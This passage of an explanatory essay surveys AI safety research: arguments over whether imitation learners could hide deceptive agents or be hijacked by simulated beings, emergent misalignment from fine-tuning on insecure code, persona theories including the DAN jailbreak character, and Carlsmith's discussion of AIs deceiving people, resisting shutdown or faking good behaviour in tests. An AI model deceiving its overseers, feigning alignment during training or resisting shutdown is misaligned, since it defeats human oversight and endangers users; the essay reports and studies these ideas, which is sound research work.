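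Cohen and Hutter restate this as a claim about simplicity. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. They reply that the simpler idea doesn't fit the data. People who agonize for hours over the wording of a paper still don't take over the world to make sure the paper is good. Even if every example in some special context happened to fit optimal planning, a model that planned optimally there and behaved like a human everywhere else would be more complicated than one that always behaved like a human.

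The reply is strong against a perfect planner, because human data contain many examples of people settling for less than the best outcome. It is weaker against Krueger's own example, in which the planner is only slightly wrong. Training will correct such an error wherever it affects a prediction, but not if it matters only in situations that the data don't cover. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was, and accepted that small mistakes in imitation might be harmless and that designers might be able to rule out models that plan.

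In Yudkowsky's versions of the argument, the imitator's planning subroutine might find that controlling humanity serves its own purposes. Cohen and Hutter answer that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. Suppose the subroutine works out which emails someone would send to get a batch of computers made. This puts a few values in the machine's memory but sends no emails, and the imitator uses those values to predict what the person will type next.

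A related argument, which they adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about learned optimizers, involves deception. An agent inside the imitator copies humans faithfully during training so that training won't alter it, then pursues its own goal once people start using the system. They give two replies:

- The agent would need to believe that its outputs affect a world that continues after the current calculation. Nothing in its training depends on this belief, so a simpler agent would do without it.
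- During training, the agent's only useful contribution is to let the part that imitates humans do its work. A component that always answered "yes" would do the same job, so training should gradually put the agent's parameters to better use.

Cohen and Hutter admit that the second reply isn't conclusive, because the argument gets more complicated if the agent and the imitating part of the network share parameters. They also point out that the 2019 paper's examples concern reinforcement learners, so nobody had made a detailed case for the same danger in imitators.

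### Christiano's simulated civilization

Christiano himself proposed the strangest of the six arguments in 2016. Suppose a very powerful predictor considers every possible explanation of its data and gives more weight to simple ones. One explanation is that the data come from intelligent beings in some other, simulated world. These beings guess that such predictors exist and broadcast data matching what one might see, so that the predictor gives weight to this explanation. They then insert well-timed false predictions that lead people to build an AI serving the beings' interests.

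The beings can't know which world the predictor is in, so they choose at random among worlds that are important and easy to exploit. Cohen and Hutter think the argument fails here, because the predictor could instead use a hypothesis without the beings, in which its data come directly from one of these worlds, chosen at random. Both hypotheses have to specify which world it is and where in that world the data come from, but the one with beings also has to describe them and their decision to broadcast.

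Christiano's argument works only if it takes less information to describe a simple universe in which the beings evolve and work out which worlds matter than to describe "important and exploitable worlds" directly. Cohen and Hutter find this very unlikely, since the beings would have to commit resources to a scheme whose success they could never confirm. They add that if this explanation were the simplest, we should also believe that such beings have been feeding us our own experiences. Christiano claimed only that his argument might be right for the systems people will build, and the disagreement is unresolved.

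### Why the defense doesn't extend to reasoning models

Cohen had argued a year earlier, with Bengio and others, that an imitator always gives some probability to non-human behavior and that reinforcement learning can exploit this. The two positions are compatible. If the reward-seeking program in that argument is 1,000 bits longer than the true one, an ideal imitator might give it about 10⁻³⁰¹ times as much weight and so essentially never act on it. But a reinforcement learner with a KL penalty can switch to the program's behavior whenever the reward outweighs the one-time penalty.

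A possibility that is negligible in a pure imitator can therefore become likely after outcome training, especially with a tiny penalty or none. Cohen and Hutter accept this limit. They say the risk from long-term planning agents contrasts starkly with the risk from imitators, and they want regulators to restrict such agents without delaying imitators. R1 isn't obviously a long-term planner, but neither it nor any other chatbot trained further on ratings or results is a pure imitator.

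The argument also covers only extinction. Gwern Branwen's story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* imagines a model that comes to think it is a superintelligent AI in a story and continues the plot. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so a model that imitates them would write only a vague account of it. This is a good answer about world takeover, but authors do know how to write malicious code or dangerous medical advice, which can do harm even when a fictional character produces it.

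### Bad code and broad malice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed how easily a model can take on such a character. They had first reported the effect in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As they expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

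The model also changed in ways the researchers hadn't expected, which they called emergent misalignment. When users asked ordinary questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the same training, the rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

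Their comparisons help to explain it:

| Training examples | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| The same insecure code, where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class | No |
| Compliance with harmful requests | No comparable effect |

The third row uses the same code as the first, so the code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from the intention the examples seem to imply. Giving someone flawed code without a warning looks malicious, unlike giving it to a teacher who asked for it.

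Training on lists of numbers could produce the effect too. The team had a model continue lists of numbers while following a hidden instruction to be evil, then trained GPT-4o on the lists without the instruction. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model gave misaligned answers, mostly when questions were formatted like the training examples.

This was imitation learning from start to finish, since the models only copied examples. They were lightly tuned, with no reward for results and no rater to fool. The team also found the effect in a Qwen model that had never had any training as an assistant, so it doesn't depend on what companies do to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. (That model answered everything with code, so the team had to put its questions inside a web program. This made some answers hard to classify, such as a script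 that displays an invitation to join a cult.)

Emergent misalignment doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter, because people have said all of these things, but it does undermine a broader reading of Christiano's guarantee. The copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do" only if it is copying *you*. A language model has learned from millions of people and the characters they invented, and a few thousand examples can change which of them it resembles.

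### Characters learned from human writing

Anthropic's *persona selection model* builds this idea into a general theory, in which a language model learns to simulate a wide range of characters as it learns to predict text. Later training selects one character, the helpful assistant, and refines it. Anthropic compares the model to an actor or author, with the assistant as one of its roles. On this view, training a model to insert security flaws is evidence about the assistant's character. An assistant that does this is probably malicious or sarcastic, and such a character would behave badly in other situations too.

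The company thinks human-like behavior is the default result of current training, and wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it. This helps if the goal is a model that understands people. But human writing includes many villains, so human-likeness alone doesn't determine whether the model is safe.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity inside a language model that is strongest when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so.

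*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looked for the origin of such patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting it in a misaligned model restored nearly normal behavior. Of a million web documents, those most closely connected with these patterns were often stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

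However, further training on those stories didn't reliably make the models misaligned, while training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Villainous answers to users' questions apparently teach a model that the assistant is a villain, whereas stories teach it what villains are like. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the format from that of the language model's wording, which may also matter. The result suggests that dark fiction in the training data is less dangerous than bad examples of how the assistant should reply.

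Reinforcement learning can bring out the same characters. When OpenAI rewarded its reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code or incorrect advice, the model sometimes described a role in its chain of thought other than its usual one as ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" persona or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character users had invented to get around ChatGPT's rules. Models that OpenAI rewarded for correct advice did this much less often. The visible reasoning was a useful warning here, but OpenAI was rewarding plainly bad behavior, whereas ordinary outcome training rewards right answers.

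*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the theory doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be or whether the character explains everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, so that some bad answers come from this damage rather than from a consistent harmful character.

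It is also less clear that the theory fits models trained heavily on outcome rewards. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* describes an alternative in which large amounts of reinforcement learning distort the existing character instead of switching to another. If so, the resulting character might not resemble anyone in human writing, and knowledge of people would be less useful for predicting its behaviour.

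### Whether safe motives have to be human

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, think such distortion would be fatal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current methods produce AIs with many strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. A superintelligent AI with such drives, they say, would want a world that is worthless to us and would be able to create it.

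In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith thought it quite plausible that AIs' motives will remain alien in important ways, but disputed that this necessarily makes them unsafe. He agreed that an AI that pursues its own long-term vision of the future as hard as it can would need almost perfect values. He thought developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions safely, and that this leaves much more room for error. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, but wrote it in a personal capacity.

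The most important requirement for that purpose is that an AI reject rogue actions, such as deceiving its users or copying itself to another computer without permission. Carlsmith compared this to a person who refuses to lie, whatever the lie might achieve, rather than one who tries to reduce the number of lies in the world. Christiano's act-based agents rely on something similar, since the user's disapproval of an action is supposed to rule it out.

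An AI could reliably reject such actions for reasons that no human would have. Carlsmith compared AIs with alien motives to image-recognition systems. These systems evidently don't see as we do, because they can make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would never fool a person. But they are reliable enough to be useful, including on many pictures unlike those in their training. The test of safety is whether an AI fails catastrophically in the situations it actually encounters.

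On this view, how far a model has drifted from human text doesn't by itself determine whether it is safe, whether it is a pure imitator or heavily trained on outcomes. Betley and colleagues' models failed Carlsmith's test even though their behaviour was still recognizably human. Carlsmith also observed that when AIs had deceived people or resisted shutdown, they had mostly done so for reasons people could understand, such as finishing a task, being helpful or playing a recognizable character. He hadn't yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue for a truly alien long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

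Human-likeness still has practical value in Carlsmith's argument, because it helps people predict what an AI will do in a new situation. An AI with strange motives and long-term goals may look for a harmful plan that its rules don't quite forbid, and one that fakes good behavior during tests would make the tests misleading. Carlsmith was more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs of intermediate ability could be safe despite alien motives. But he thought it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to turn down power, and he wanted any period of doing so to be short.
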